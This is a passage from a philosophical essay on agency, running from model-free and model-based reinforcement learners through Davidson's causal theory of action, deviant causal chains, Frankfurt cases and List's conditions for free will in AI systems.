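Here r is the reward the learner has just received and α sets how fast it learns, say 0.1. If Q starts at 0, it rises to 0.1 after one rewarded press, 0.19 after two, and close to 1 after long training. The poisoning takes place away from the lever, so no press triggers an update and Q stays close to 1. The learner therefore presses when the lever comes back. With no pellets arriving, Q falls to about 0.9, then 0.81, but it would fall the same way if nobody had poisoned the food. Devaluation makes no difference, as with Adams's overtrained rats.

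The model-based learner stores the probability that pressing brings a pellet, here 1, and the value V of a pellet, also 1. Pressing is worth 1 × 1 = 1. The poisoning changes V to −1, so the next time the learner considers pressing, it calculates 1 × (−1) = −1. Doing nothing is better, so it doesn't press even once.

The model-free learner can still adapt if the poisoned pellets arrive during the test. Q then falls to 0.8, 0.62 and 0.46, and drops below zero after the seventh pellet, when the learner stops pressing. It is an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition, because its policy changes once its actions have worse results. By Dickinson's criteria, its pressing was never goal-directed, because it never depended on knowledge that pressing brings food. The two standards give different results for any system that can learn that an action has become harmful only by taking it and experiencing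 the result.

Rats do not fit the model-based account perfectly either. Perez and Dickinson point out that a simple model-based learner relies on the probability that an action brings a reward. Such a learner should have been equally sensitive to devaluation on the two schedules in the 1983 experiment, because a press was equally likely to bring a reward on both.

### Whether learning machines act for reasons

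Researchers routinely call reinforcement learners "agents", and Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that they are right to. He contrasts them with programs trained by supervised learning, which learn to match their outputs to examples that people have labelled. Both kinds meet Dretske's requirement, since both learn to produce particular outputs in response to particular inputs. But only reinforcement learning is sensitive to what an output is good for. A program that labels photographs gets each label right or wrong, and the label has no effect on which photograph comes next. A program that learns chess by winning and losing can learn to give up a knight because of the position this leads to ten moves later.

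This argument also applies to model-free learners, as long as their actions affect what they face next. A program with only stored values can learn to sacrifice the knight, because the value of each move comes to reflect the wins that tended to follow it. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets a stricter standard, on which the essential property of an agent is the ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. A purely model-free program would fail this test, but an overtrained rat might pass, since it can still model the results of other actions even if it no longer models the results of pressing the lever.

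The lower standard seems better for agency as such. Someone who means to stop at the shop but drives home by his usual route out of habit has still driven home, and nobody would say that the journey merely happened to him. He also has the habit because the route used to get him where he wanted to go. That evening, though, his goal of stopping at the shop didn't control which way he turned.

Butlin gives models of the world a different role, arguing that reinforcement learners that use a model to compare the results of possible actions before choosing one can reasonably be said to act for reasons. This is plausible because the model-based learner stores two facts, that pressing would bring the pellet and that the pellet is bad, which function as a belief and a desire. It stops pressing because of these facts, and would have acted differently if either had been different. The model-free learner's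 history also explains its pressing, but the learner has only a tendency to press and nothing that corresponds to a reason for pressing.

Many philosophers think that acting for reasons takes more than this. Christine Korsgaard, for example, holds that a desire moves an animal directly, whereas a person can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. The rat that stops pressing does not ask whether disliking the pellet is a good reason to stop. A search program, however far ahead it looks, also cannot evaluate the measure of reward it uses to compare outcomes.

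If people had to reflect before every action they took for a reason, they could never begin, because reflecting is also something they do for reasons. Korsgaard's view avoids this regress if it requires only the ability to reflect. A woman who jumps out of the way of a bus then acts for a reason because she is able to consider whether to jump, even though she had no time to do so. But she jumped because the bus was coming and she did not want it to hit her, and much the same is true of a dog that jumps out of the way beside her. Her ability to reflect matters for responsibility, but it played no part in making her jump. Korsgaard accepts that animals act, so her objection counts against saying that the rat and the search program have reasons, but leaves open whether they are agents.

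## A climber who lets go and the causes of human action

When a rat stops pressing a lever for a pellet it has learned to dislike, it stops because of two states inside it, one that works like a belief and one that works like a desire. In 1963 Donald Davidson explained human action in much the same way. Suppose Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes that going to Gus is a way to get one. Together, the desire and the belief give him a reason to go. On Davidson's theory, a movement is an intentional action if a belief and a desire that give a reason for it also cause it in the right way. "Desire" here covers any attitude in favour of something, including a sense of duty or a passing urge.

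### Two reasons and one "because"

Many philosophers of the time thought that reasons explain actions without causing them. When we learn that a driver raised his arm to signal a turn, we understand why he did it, and this seems to be because we can fit the movement into a pattern. Davidson replied that fitting the pattern is not enough. Suppose Larry wants both a haircut and a cream soda, and Gus sells both. Either desire would make sense of the trip, but Larry went only for the haircut. Davidson argued that the best explanation of the difference is that only the desire for a haircut caused him to go.

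A. I. Melden, one of the philosophers Davidson was arguing against, had objected that wanting to signal a turn can't cause someone to signal intentionally. He held that a cause must be logically independent of its effect, and nobody counts as intentionally signalling unless he wants to signal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action uses sunburn to explain the mistake. A burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the sun and the burn are still separate things.

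A better objection is that something other than a cause could pick out Larry's reason. Löhrer and Sehon suggest looking at what a person would have done if things had been different. For example, if Mary would have eaten asparagus even if it had tasted bad, but not if it had been unhealthy, then her reason for eating it is that it is healthy. This test needs some care in Larry's case, because he might have gone for the soda if he hadn't needed a haircut. Still, he would have kept walking if he had heard that Gus was out of soda, and would have had to reconsider if he had heard that Gus was fully booked. A causalist can explain why these things are true of Larry by saying that his desire for a haircut is producing his behaviour, while Löhrer and Sehon have to treat his having that purpose as a basic fact.

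*Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* argues that Davidson's argument has a gap, because a causalist must also say something about how strongly each desire motivated Larry to explain why one moved him and the other did not. That is true, but we can often identify a cause without knowing why it prevailed. Davidson pointed out that someone can see a rock break a window without knowing which blows break which windows. He also allowed that people can be wrong about their own reasons. A man may think he poisoned Charles to spare him pain when he really did it to get Charles out of the way. It is hard to see what he would be wrong about if there were no fact about which motive made him do it.

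### The loosened grip

Davidson found the best-known difficulty for his own theory. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This belief and desire unnerve him so much that his hand loosens, and the man falls. The climber had a reason to loosen his hold, and the reason caused his hand to loosen, but his grip failed and letting go was not something he did.

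Philosophers call the causal path from the climber's desire to his loosened grip a deviant causal chain. In another of Davidson's examples, which he took from Daniel Bennett, the deviation occurs after the agent acts. A man shoots at his enemy and misses widely, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man fired intentionally, but he hardly killed his enemy intentionally. Mele and Moser deal with such cases by requiring, roughly, that events not depart significantly from the course the agent had evidence to expect. It is unclear how much departure is significant, but the line between a lucky shot and an intentional killing is also unclear. Their condition does not help with the climber, because the deviation in his case occurs before he has done anything.

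Davidson considered adding another step, in which the climber's desire to be rid of the weight makes him want to loosen his hold. But that further desire could unnerve him too. Davidson still believed that reasons are causes, but he gave up hope of saying what "the right way" is, which others have tried to do.

Alfred Mele suggested that the intention must be the proximate cause of the action, with nothing in between. The climber's letting go would then not count as an action, because his nervousness came between it and his intention. But nerve signals and muscle contractions always come between an intention and a moving hand. One could say that the action starts with the first nerve signal, but we would still need to know why the signals and contractions are part of the action and the nervousness is not.

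Christopher Peacocke, John Bishop and Michael Smith have developed different versions of another proposal, that the movement must be sensitive to what the agent thinks he needs to do. A climber who lets go deliberately will open his fingers wider if the rope is sticky, and will undo a safety latch if he notices one. The unnerved climber would do neither. The proposal therefore distinguishes the two climbers correctly, for much the same reason that moving the cheese distinguishes the adaptive mouse from the clockwork one.

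Peacocke also described a case that sensitivity does not exclude. A neurophysiologist reads a man's intentions from his brain and decides to produce exactly the motor impulses needed to carry them out. The man's movements match his intentions in every detail. But Buckareff (2025) reports in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that philosophers widely agree the man is not acting, because it is up to the neurophysiologist how his body moves. If a machine relayed the same signals past an injury to his spine, most people would probably say that he was moving his own hand. A causalist can exclude the neurophysiologist case by requiring that the causal chain not pass through anyone else's intentions. But the obvious reason for this requirement is that the neurophysiologist could decide otherwise and so has control, which the causal conditions were supposed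 to explain.

Buckareff applies the point to a man whom neuroscientists manipulate just before he deliberates. They press a button that makes him more selfish, so that he is certain to decide on murder. Buckareff concludes that the man's decision is not even an intentional action, let alone a free one. This is harder to accept than in Peacocke's case, because the man still weighs up the murder himself and his body does what he decides.

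Most causalists now require an intention to sustain and guide a movement until it is finished, instead of merely setting it off. This rules out the climber's case, because his desire sets off a tremor and then does nothing further. But some actions end too quickly to be guided. Kelley's *A Control Theory of Action* gives the example of a frog catching a fly with its tongue, which is much like the snake's strike that was a problem for Rosenblueth and colleagues. Causalists also need to explain what "guide" means, because if the climber's fear rose and fell with the load on the rope, it could keep adjusting his grip without his doing anything.

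The Stanford Encyclopedia reports no agreed solution to this problem, and several philosophers doubt that there can be one. This is less damaging to the causal theory than it sounds, because perception raises a similar problem. Seeing a vase plausibly requires the vase to cause one's experience in the right way. There is no agreed account of what the right way is, but few people conclude that the vase plays no causal role in seeing it.

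### Frankfurt's spider and the coasting car

Harry Frankfurt thought causalists were wrong to define action by its prior causes. In *The Importance of What We Care About* (1988), which reprints his 1978 essay on action, he grants that actions have causes but denies that an action must have "a prior causal history of any particular kind". For him, a movement is an action if the person is guiding it while it happens.

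His account starts from purposive behaviour, which he defines by persistence and by a condition close to the one Nagel used to exclude the ball in the bowl. A person's pupils behave purposively when they widen in fading light, but a mechanism in the person guides them, not the person. He defines action as purposive movement that the agent guides.

Frankfurt compares a spider walking along the ground with one whose legs move in the same pattern because a boy is pulling strings tied to them. Only the first spider controls its legs. Frankfurt uses this contrast to argue that agency does not require intention. The boy resembles Peacocke's neurophysiologist, because in both cases somebody else moves the limbs in a way that would suit their owner.

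Guidance does not require constant effort. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, quotes Frankfurt's example of a driver whose car is coasting downhill. Like Ferrero's sailor with a fair wind, the driver does not need to intervene, but the car's movement is under his guidance because he is ready and able to step in.

On this account the climber does not act, because he is not guiding his hand when it loosens. Now suppose his nerves start his grip slipping, and he notices that he could tighten it but lets it keep slipping because that suits him. He is then in the same position as the driver, so the account implies that he is letting the man fall, which seems right. We would miss this if we looked only at what started the movement.

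Guidance may not be a real alternative to beliefs and desires, though. The driver is ready to brake at the bend because he wants to stay on the road and thinks braking will keep him there. Di Nucci accepts that such states may play some causal part, but he objects to treating them as what makes a movement an action, because he thinks deviant chains trouble us precisely when the agent lacks control. He admits that this alone does not refute causalists, who might be able to explain control in their own terms.

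Frankfurt also leaves it unclear when an agent is guiding a movement and when a mechanism inside the agent is. The spider's nervous system coordinates its legs, and a person's nervous system adjusts her pupils. Burge tries to make this distinction by requiring that the behaviour come from the whole organism, but this requirement has its own difficulties. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) criticises later versions of Frankfurt's view that are meant to cover habits and automatic behaviour.

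Kelley proposes that action is movement that the mover controls, and that guidance is only one kind of control. Causation by a belief and a desire is another kind, and the frog's shot at the fly involves yet another. This explains why each of the rival theories fits some cases and not others. The proposal therefore depends on its account of control, which Kelley gives in terms of an aim, a condition on what would happen in other circumstances, and a condition on how the aim explains the movement. The unnerved climber's desire supplies an aim, so the other two conditions must exclude him, which still requires finding the right kind of explanation.

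### Whether the causal theory leaves the agent out

Some critics think no repair could work because a chain of mental events leading to a movement contains nobody who acts. David Velleman describes a man who meets an old friend to settle a small disagreement, takes offence, and ends up shouting. The man later realises that grievances had built up for weeks and led him to break off the friendship. His desires caused a decision, which caused the shouting, but he may feel that his resentment was speaking, not him.

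Velleman concludes that a full action needs a mental state that the agent cannot disown in this way, and he proposes the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Michael Bratman looks instead to a person's long-standing policies about which desires to treat as reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency, Mele replies that no desire can play the part of the agent, because desires do not deliberate or decide as agents do, and that the agent is just the human being. Mele also thinks that the man who shouts does take part in his action, though defectively. This seems right, because the man still shouted, however much he regrets it, which is different from the climber's hand slipping.

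In *Agency and Actions*, Hornsby (2004) raises a deeper objection that adding more mental states would not answer. She describes people who intentionally refrain from taking a chocolate, let a telephone ring, or pay no attention to someone irritating. In each case the person does something intentionally, but there need not be an event that is their doing it. We explain these cases the same way we explain movements. If a woman spoils a show because she wants revenge on the producer, the explanation is much the same whether she drugged the lead performer's drink or failed to turn up. Hornsby concludes that we are explaining why a person did something, and that causalists have changed the question to why an event occurred.

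Her examples are a good reason not to equate actions with bodily movements. A cat waiting at a mousehole is also doing something, and much of what it does is keep still. Kelley suggests that omissions consist partly of mental events such as decisions. This fits the person who decides against the chocolate, but not someone who ignores a bore without thinking about it.

The examples are weaker evidence that the agent has disappeared. As O'Brien reports, causalists reply that the beliefs and desires in their theory are the agent's own. An account of how an agent's thoughts produce her behaviour need not leave her out, just as an account of how muscles and joints work in walking does not leave out the walker. Hornsby herself accepts that "she did it because she wanted revenge" states a causal fact. On her view, we can deny that the climber let go because he wanted to be rid of the weight, since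 he did not let go at all. But the verdict that he did not let go is what we wanted to explain.

### Anscombe's question

Elizabeth Anscombe identified intentional actions differently, as those to which a certain question "why?" applies, one that asks for the agent's reason. In her example, a man is moving his arm up and down. Asked why, he answers that he is operating a pump. Asked why again, he says he is pumping water into a house, and then that he is doing so to poison the people who live there. The answers show how each thing he does is a means to the next, and each gives a description under which his action is intentional. The question does not apply to a description if he answers, "I was not aware I was doing that."

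He also knows what he is doing without observing it. I have to look at the board to find out what somebody else is writing, but not to find out what I am writing. Anscombe used a shopping list to illustrate the unusual relation between this knowledge and the action. If a shopper comes home with margarine when his list has butter on it, the mistake is in what he did, but if a detective following him writes down "butter", the mistake is in the record. Like the shopping list, an agent's knowledge of his own action sets the standard for what he does.

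If we ask the climber why he is letting go, he will say that he isn't, and that his hand is slipping. He may know without looking that his fingers are opening, since Anscombe thinks we also know the position of our limbs without observation. But his knowledge is like the detective's record, because if he is wrong about his fingers, the mistake is in his belief rather than in what his hand does.

Her account describes the climber's situation well, but its requirement that people know what they are intentionally doing may be too strong. Davidson imagined a man pressing hard on a stack of paper to make ten carbon copies, unsure whether the tenth is coming out. If it is, he is making ten copies intentionally without knowing it. The reply "I was not aware I was doing that" doesn't establish the requirement either, because it usually expresses complete unawareness, and the man is aware of what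 he is trying to do.

Davidson's original argument also poses a difficulty. Asked why he poisoned Charles, the man will answer "to spare him pain", but he may be wrong about his reason. Nobody can ask a spider why it acted, so the question at best identifies the kind of action people are capable of.

### Desires and actions as dispositions

The sensitivity that distinguishes a deliberate release from a slip concerns what the climber would do in other circumstances. Dispositional accounts hold that desire or action consists in facts of this kind. Robert Stalnaker held that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The condition about beliefs allows for mistakes, as in Davidson's example of a man who wants to go to London, England, and boards a plane marked "London" that is bound for London, Ontario. Boarding it would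 get him to England if he were right about its destination.

Michael Smith distinguishes desires from beliefs by their dispositions. A climber's belief that the rope is dry tends to disappear when he feels that it is wet, but his desire for it to be dry tends to persist and disposes him to dry it.

Stalnaker's formula concerns what someone is disposed to do, so it can't by itself explain the difference between doing something and having it happen. It does help to distinguish a desire from a case of nerves. Suppose the rope runs through a device that releases it when squeezed. A climber who wants to drop the other man, and knows how the device works, is disposed to squeeze. Fear would still make his hand go slack. The movement his desire leads to depends on what he believes about the rope, but fear leads to the same movement whatever he believes. Smith adds that a person who acts also exercises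 a capacity to put a desire and a belief together. The unnerved climber has both, but exercising that capacity is not what makes his hand loosen.

John Hyman and Maria Alvarez hold that an action is the exercise of a power to cause a change. In this broad sense, perhaps the climber acts when he drops the man, as a branch does when it breaks under someone's weight. Alvarez has also argued that agency in a stricter sense is a power to act or refrain, which the climber does not exercise. For Hyman, an act is intentional because it manifests a desire, and a disposition can have effects that do not manifest it. Suppose somebody taps a fragile glass, and a marksman who hates the ringing shoots it to pieces. The glass broke after a tap, but its breaking did not manifest its fragility. Similarly, the slipping hand is an effect of the climber's desire but manifests his nervousness.

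This describes the case well, and it places deviant chains within a wider pattern that isn't specific to minds. But it does not provide the analysis that Davidson gave up on. We can say which physical process counts as the glass's fragility at work, but we still have to say what distinguishes a movement that manifests a desire from one that merely results from it, and the natural answers are again sensitivity and guidance.

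A disposition can also be present without ever showing itself. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, though it won't break if someone drops it. Philosophers say that the foam masks its fragility. A disposition is finkish if the circumstances that should trigger it remove it first, as when a boy wants to dive from the high board until he stands on it. Desires are often masked. A climber might want to be rid of the weight but hold on out of loyalty, or decide to let go but be too terrified to loosen his grip on the rope. So people who want something don't always do what they think will bring it about.

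The obvious remedy is to say that he will do it if nothing interferes, but this risks being empty if the only sign of interference is that he did not do it. Davidson made a similar complaint about theories that refer to "overriding" desires, because it is unclear how we know that a desire overrides the others except by seeing the person act on it. We can check for interference with the glass independently by taking away the foam, and we can sometimes do the same with a desire. If a third climber takes over the rope and the loyal man gratefully lets go, that is evidence of what he wanted all along.

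The check is harder to make when the obstacle is part of the person. Davidson mentions a man who might have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it worth doing. If he always has the good sense not to drink it, a dispositional account needs some other way for the yen to show. He may keep thinking about it, put the paint on a high shelf, or drink a harmless imitation as soon as someone offers him one. Leaving aside whether a being with no tendency to act could have desires at all, it is hard to see what this man's yen would amount to if none of these things were true.

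## A man with no alternative and the freedom to choose

People usually assume that someone who acts freely could have done something else. One version of this assumption is that a person is morally responsible for an action only if he could have avoided it. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, called this the principle of alternate possibilities and argued that it is false.

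In Frankfurt's first example, a man decides to do something, and then somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If the threat frightens him so much that he forgets his decision and acts out of terror, he is hardly to blame. But suppose he acts on his earlier decision. He had no real alternative, because he would have given in to the threat if he had decided differently. Yet the threat had no effect on what he did, so it seems to be no excuse. One could object that he was always free to defy the threat and take the penalty, so Frankfurt changed the example.

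In the new version, which Steward (2021) describes in *Frankfurt cases, alternative possibilities and agency as a two-way power*, Black wants a man called Jones (not the Jones in the sprinkler example) to vote for Clinton, but would rather not reveal his involvement. Black knows that Jones always blushes when he is about to consider voting for Bush. If Jones blushes, Black will trigger a mechanism in Jones's brain that makes him decide on Clinton and stick to that decision until he has voted. Jones does not blush. He decides on Clinton for his own reasons and votes for him, and Black does nothing.

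Jones could not have voted for Bush, but it would be odd to excuse him or deny him credit for that reason, because everything happened as it would have without Black. Readers who think Jones could have resisted can imagine Black using a stronger method, such as hypnosis or direct control of Jones's nerves, and Frankfurt lets them replace Black with a machine or a force of nature. Frankfurt concludes that being unable to do otherwise excuses a person only if it is the only reason they acted as they did.

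The example also suggests that people can act freely without alternatives. Jones's reasons caused his vote, and he guided his hand as he marked the ballot. Both are facts about what happened, so they hold even though he had no alternative. But his vote fails a simple version of the causal test. If somebody gives him good reasons to prefer Bush, he will blush, Black will step in, and he will still vote for Clinton. Black masks Jones's tendency to vote as he prefers, much as foam masks the fragility of a glass, and an experimenter could reveal the tendency by removing Black.

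### What the blush proves

David Widerker, Robert Kane and Carl Ginet objected that the example does not explain how Black can know in time what Jones will decide. Suppose Jones has not blushed. If this guarantees that he will decide on Clinton, then something in Jones determined his decision before he made it. Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, and philosophers who think nobody is responsible if it is true will not agree that Jones is responsible. If the absence of a blush does not guarantee his decision, Jones could still decide on Bush without blushing. Black would then be too late to stop him, so Jones had an alternative.

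Frankfurt, whose own example used a twitch as the sign rather than a blush, answered part of this in a footnote. He thought that, on any plausible view, a decision has earlier stages that help to cause it, and that the example does not require still earlier events to determine those stages. So it may have been open whether Jones would blush, even if his decision followed from his not blushing. But then he had an alternative at that earlier point, because he could have blushed. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* calls this a thin alternative, and John Martin Fischer named it a "flicker" of freedom.

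A blush seems too slight to make anyone responsible for a vote, especially since Jones cannot blush at will. Fischer and others therefore require a "robust" alternative, something Jones could have freely done to avoid responsibility. Ginet held that Jones is responsible only if he could have prevented the sign. Loutensock objects in *Ginet's Argument against Frankfurt Cases* that this assumes the principle in dispute. The objection is fair if Ginet is trying to prove the principle, but someone who already accepts it only has to show that Frankfurt has not removed every alternative.

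Even if Frankfurt is right about Jones, it does not follow that responsibility is compatible with determinism, as Fischer pointed out in *Responsibility and Control* (1982). One reason is that Black removes Jones's alternatives without affecting what he does, whereas in a deterministic world the causes that rule out a person's alternatives also produce his action. Kadri Vihvelin thinks responsibility and determinism are compatible, but she argues in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* that stories like Frankfurt's should not persuade anyone to give up the principle.

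### Responsibility and the power to refrain

Steward distinguishes two reasons why alternatives may matter. The first is that it may be unfair to blame people for what they could not avoid, though she has some sympathy with Frankfurt's view that this is a mistake. The second is that nothing counts as an action unless the agent could have refrained from it. Water has to dissolve salt that somebody puts in it, whereas an agent's power to act is "two-way", because she may or may not exercise it in the circumstances that allow her to.

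On this view, Jones did have an alternative. If Black had stepped in, Jones's brain and body would have done what they do when he decides and votes, but he would not have acted. Steward thinks we hold him responsible partly because he exercised a power he need not have exercised. The alternative matters because it makes the vote his action, so it doesn't have to offer him a way to avoid blame.

Whether this works depends on Black's method. If Black controls Jones's nerves directly, he is like Peacocke's neurophysiologist, and Jones plausibly does nothing. If Black uses a threat, Jones acts but could defy him. The case is harder if Black would give Jones an irresistible desire to vote for Clinton. Jones would then look for Clinton's name on the ballot and ask for another pencil if his broke, so his voting looks like an action even though he could not help it. Steward could reply that Jones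 still need not have made exactly those movements at exactly that moment. She thinks we probably always have such small freedoms, but she also says they are not what matters, and it is hard to see what other freedom a man with an irresistible desire would have.

### Degrees of freedom

On the weakest reading, a system has options if its decision variable can take more than one value. *Agency from a causal perspective* uses roughly this reading for the sprinkler. Jones has no options if the variable is which candidate he ends up voting for, because Black has left only one value, but he has two if the variable is whether he begins to consider Bush. Frankfurt grants that Jones has some say in whether Black steps in. So even on the weakest reading, whether a system has options depends on how we describe what it does.

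Dennett uses a term from engineering to make a similar idea more precise. A degree of freedom is an independent way in which a system can move or change. *Autonomy freedom and control*, an essay based on his work, gives the example of a robot arm with five degrees of freedom. It can turn on its base, bend at three joints, and open and close its pincer. If each could take ten positions, the arm would have 100,000 possible configurations. In an abstract for the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Nijmegen Lectures October 2018* (2018), Dennett wrote that culture has given human beings many more degrees of freedom than other living things, including in what to think about next. He added that we never completely solve the problem of controlling them.

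The arm has its five degrees of freedom even if nothing controls it, so they are not enough for agency. *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (Dennett, 2019) therefore treats free will as an ability to control oneself, which Dennett thinks does not depend on whether determinism is true. He distinguishes control from causation. Firing a cannon causes the ball to land where it does, but nobody controls the ball once it is in the air. A pilot, however, can steer a drone by radio until it lands. If the pilot throws away the radio and the drone steers itself, it becomes autonomous in Dennett's sense. He adds that people need to keep their thinking private from anyone who would turn them into puppets. Jones's blush exposes him to this danger.

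In a 2020 podcast interview for Preposterous Universe, Dennett told a story about a neurosurgeon who fits a man with an implant for obsessive-compulsive disorder and tells him, falsely, that her team will watch him and intervene if he is about to do something terrible. He grows careless, ends up in court, and pleads that he has no free will. Black is real but doesn't affect what Jones does, whereas the patient's belief in imaginary watchers greatly affects his behavior. He has the same options as before but controls himself less well.

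### Settling what was open

Steward holds a much stronger view of options. In the interview *Free Will* (Steward and Law, 2023), she says that agents can settle things, making the world go one way when it really could have gone another. The cup on her desk cannot do this, but many animals can. A review in Philosophy Now mentions that she extends the idea to insects and to spiders such as *Portia*, a jumping spider. Clarke, in *Agency and Incompatibilism*, examines the argument in her 2012 book, which runs roughly as follows:

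1. Whenever an agent acts, it settles something at that moment, such as whether its leg moves.
2. Nothing can settle at a given moment what earlier events have already settled.
3. If determinism is true, earlier events have already settled everything.
4. So if determinism is true, there are no agents.

This rules out cows and spiders, as well as people, as agents in a deterministic world. Steward accepts that a falling domino may in some sense settle whether the next one falls. But if the first domino's fall determined everything that followed, the third cannot settle anything when it falls.

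Clarke replies that "settle" can mean two different things. Someone who reads about the Kennedy assassination and makes up his mind that Oswald acted alone settles at that moment what he believes, because he had not made up his mind before. If determinism is true, earlier events were sufficient for him to reach this belief, so they settled it in a different sense, and a belief can be settled in both senses. If "settle" means what he does in making up his mind, premise 2 is false. If it means being the first thing sufficient for the result, premise 2 is true, but we need a reason to accept premise 1.

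Steward also argues that science gives us little reason to believe in determinism. She accepts that physical laws apply to her, as a physical thing, but thinks they may limit what she does without determining it. Planets are unusually predictable, whereas nobody can say exactly where a banknote dropped in St Mark's Square will land. This example, which she takes from Nancy Cartwright, is a good reason not to generalise from planets, but it does not show that the banknote could have landed elsewhere in the same wind.

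Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, argues that modern physics does not support the view that the past determines our choices. He proposes a model of deliberation in which an agent has more than one physically possible action, and enough control over which one it takes that the choice is not just luck. If he is right, people meet Steward's condition. Nida-Rümelin (2017), in *Freedom and the Phenomenology of Agency*, defends the condition itself by appealing to experience. She thinks when we experience ourselves or an animal as active, we experience something that could not be real if microscopic events determined the behaviour. But someone watching a cat stalk a bird does not seem to notice anything about microscopic events.

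The strong reading makes agency depend too heavily on physics. If physicists proved that determinism is true, it would be strange to conclude that a woman who jumps into a pool is no more active than one whose friend pushes her in. We would still need a name for the difference between them, and "agency" is the natural one.

### Luther's choice

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, tries to keep alternatives without giving up determinism. He proposes that a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

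- **Intentional agency:** it can act in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it has different courses of action to choose from.
- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires and intentions are the difference-making causes of what it does.

An ordinary adult signing a contract meets all three conditions, but a sleepwalker does not. The conditions do not require consciousness. They are also not enough for moral responsibility, which List thinks also requires a capacity for moral thought that most animals lack.

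Martin Luther is a possible counterexample to the second condition. When the Church told him to withdraw his criticisms, he is supposed to have said, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Dennett thought that Luther acted freely even if this was literally true. List replies that Luther could have withdrawn his criticisms, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

List also argues that we assume alternatives whenever we explain behaviour by an agent's goals. When political scientists explain why somebody voted for a party, they assume that she had several parties to choose from, compared them in the light of her preferences, and chose one on that basis. Such explanations are usually about why someone did one thing rather than another, which makes no sense if there was nothing else to do. This shows that explanations by goals require options in at least the weak sense,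 but not that they require options in Steward's sense, since the voter could compare the parties in a deterministic world too.

List interprets the intentional stance realistically, which lets him move from what an explanation assumes to what is real. Dennett holds that being predictable from that stance is what makes something a believer. List disagrees, treating the success of such explanations only as evidence that the system really is an agent, just as the success of explanations by gravity is evidence that gravity exists. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but having one is not the same as being able to drive.

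### Tea, coffee and two senses of "can"

List reconciles alternatives with determinism by distinguishing two levels of description. Suppose Anna goes into a café. She wants a hot drink, likes tea slightly more than coffee, and knows the café sells both. This describes her at the level of agency. To keep the numbers small, suppose that ten arrangements of her brain fit this description and that physical laws determine what she orders in each. She orders tea in arrangements 1 to 7 and coffee in 8 to 10. Her brain is in arrangement 4.

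She can only order tea given arrangement 4, but she can order either option given only her wants and beliefs. List thinks free will requires alternatives only in the second sense, because choosing is something agents do and there are no choices at the physical level. The best higher-level explanation of a system may therefore leave several futures open, even if each physical state leads to only one.

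The example can also illustrate his test for difference-making causes. A state is a difference-making cause of an action if the person would not have acted that way without it, and would still have acted that way with it in other similar circumstances. Arrangement 4 fails the test because Anna would also have ordered tea in arrangement 3 or 5. Her intention to order tea passes because she would not have ordered tea without it, and with it she would have ordered tea even if some neurons had fired differently.

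Someone might pass this test without being in control. The nervous climber would not have dropped the other man if he had not wanted to be rid of the weight, and that desire might also unnerve him in most similar situations. We could exclude him by counting situations in which he is calm as similar, but List's test does not specify whether they count.

Stronger reasons explain a choice more fully, but they also leave fewer alternatives. Anna's wants and beliefs are the same in all ten arrangements, so they explain why she ordered a hot drink but not fully why she ordered tea rather than coffee. Perhaps every arrangement of Luther's brain that fitted his convictions led him to refuse. If so, he had no alternative even at the level of agency, unless we don't hold his convictions fixed.

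List points out that a choice can be predictable and still be a choice. His friends know that he will order something non-alcoholic, but he could order wine in the ordinary sense of "could", since it is on the menu and nothing would stop him if he wanted it. Thomas Hobbes described freedom in much the same way in the seventeenth century. But this sense of "could" is compatible with determinism even without a distinction between levels.

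### Shuffled cards and chess programs

A critic might say that Anna seems to have two options only because her wants and beliefs leave out the details. In the same way, players think that any card could be on top of a shuffled pack, but if they could see through the backs they would find that only one could. List can reply that his claim does not depend on anybody's ignorance, because even an observer who knew that Anna's brain was in arrangement 4 would agree that her wants and beliefs are compatible with either order.

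This reply makes the openness objective, but the cards are open in the same way, because the description "a shuffled pack" is compatible with any card being on top. Many things have several possible futures at a higher level without choosing between them. Unlike the pack, Anna compares tea with coffee, and her preference affects what she orders, but those facts fall under intentional agency and causal control. And if explaining something as an intentional agent already means assuming that it has options, no system we explain this way could fail only the second condition.

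The conditions may also be too easy to meet. A simple chess program scores every legal move by its own measure and picks the best, so it seems to have options, a goal and control. List thinks that ascribing free will to it would be an over-interpretation, because we can describe it just as well by a rule that takes each position to the next. A thermostat is even easier to describe without goals. He would ascribe free will only where treating the system as a choosing agent gives a clearly better explanation. This is often true of people, and he says it would also be true of an AI system too complex for us to explain in any other way. He does not try to settle in his paper whether any existing AI system has free will, but he argues that a system may have it even if it acts only when somebody prompts it, because its agency could be dormant the rest of the time, like a hibernating animal's.

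List's treatment of the chess program is not entirely convincing. The rule that takes each position to the next is short only if it includes the program's measure of a good move, and he concedes in a footnote that someone could say such a rule has not really eliminated choice. Without the measure, the rule would be an enormous table, and it would be far simpler to explain a strong program by its goals. So if the test is which explanation is better, some chess programs may qualify.

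Relying on what people find practical to explain is also awkward for a realist. An AI system could be too complex for us to explain today without referring to goals, but better tools could make that possible in ten years even if the system stayed the same. List can say that only our evidence would have changed. But he then needs to say what that evidence shows, and his answer is that the system has internal states that represent how things are and how they should be. A chess program stores the position on the board and scores the positions it could reach, so it seems to have simple versions of both.

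## A paralysed person and the need to influence the world

Suppose an injury has left a woman unable to move any muscle. She hears the nurses talking, wants someone to open the window, and decides to pass the time by picturing the rooms of her childhood home. She seems to have preferences and make choices, but they change nothing outside her. If every agent must influence the world around it, she is not an agent.

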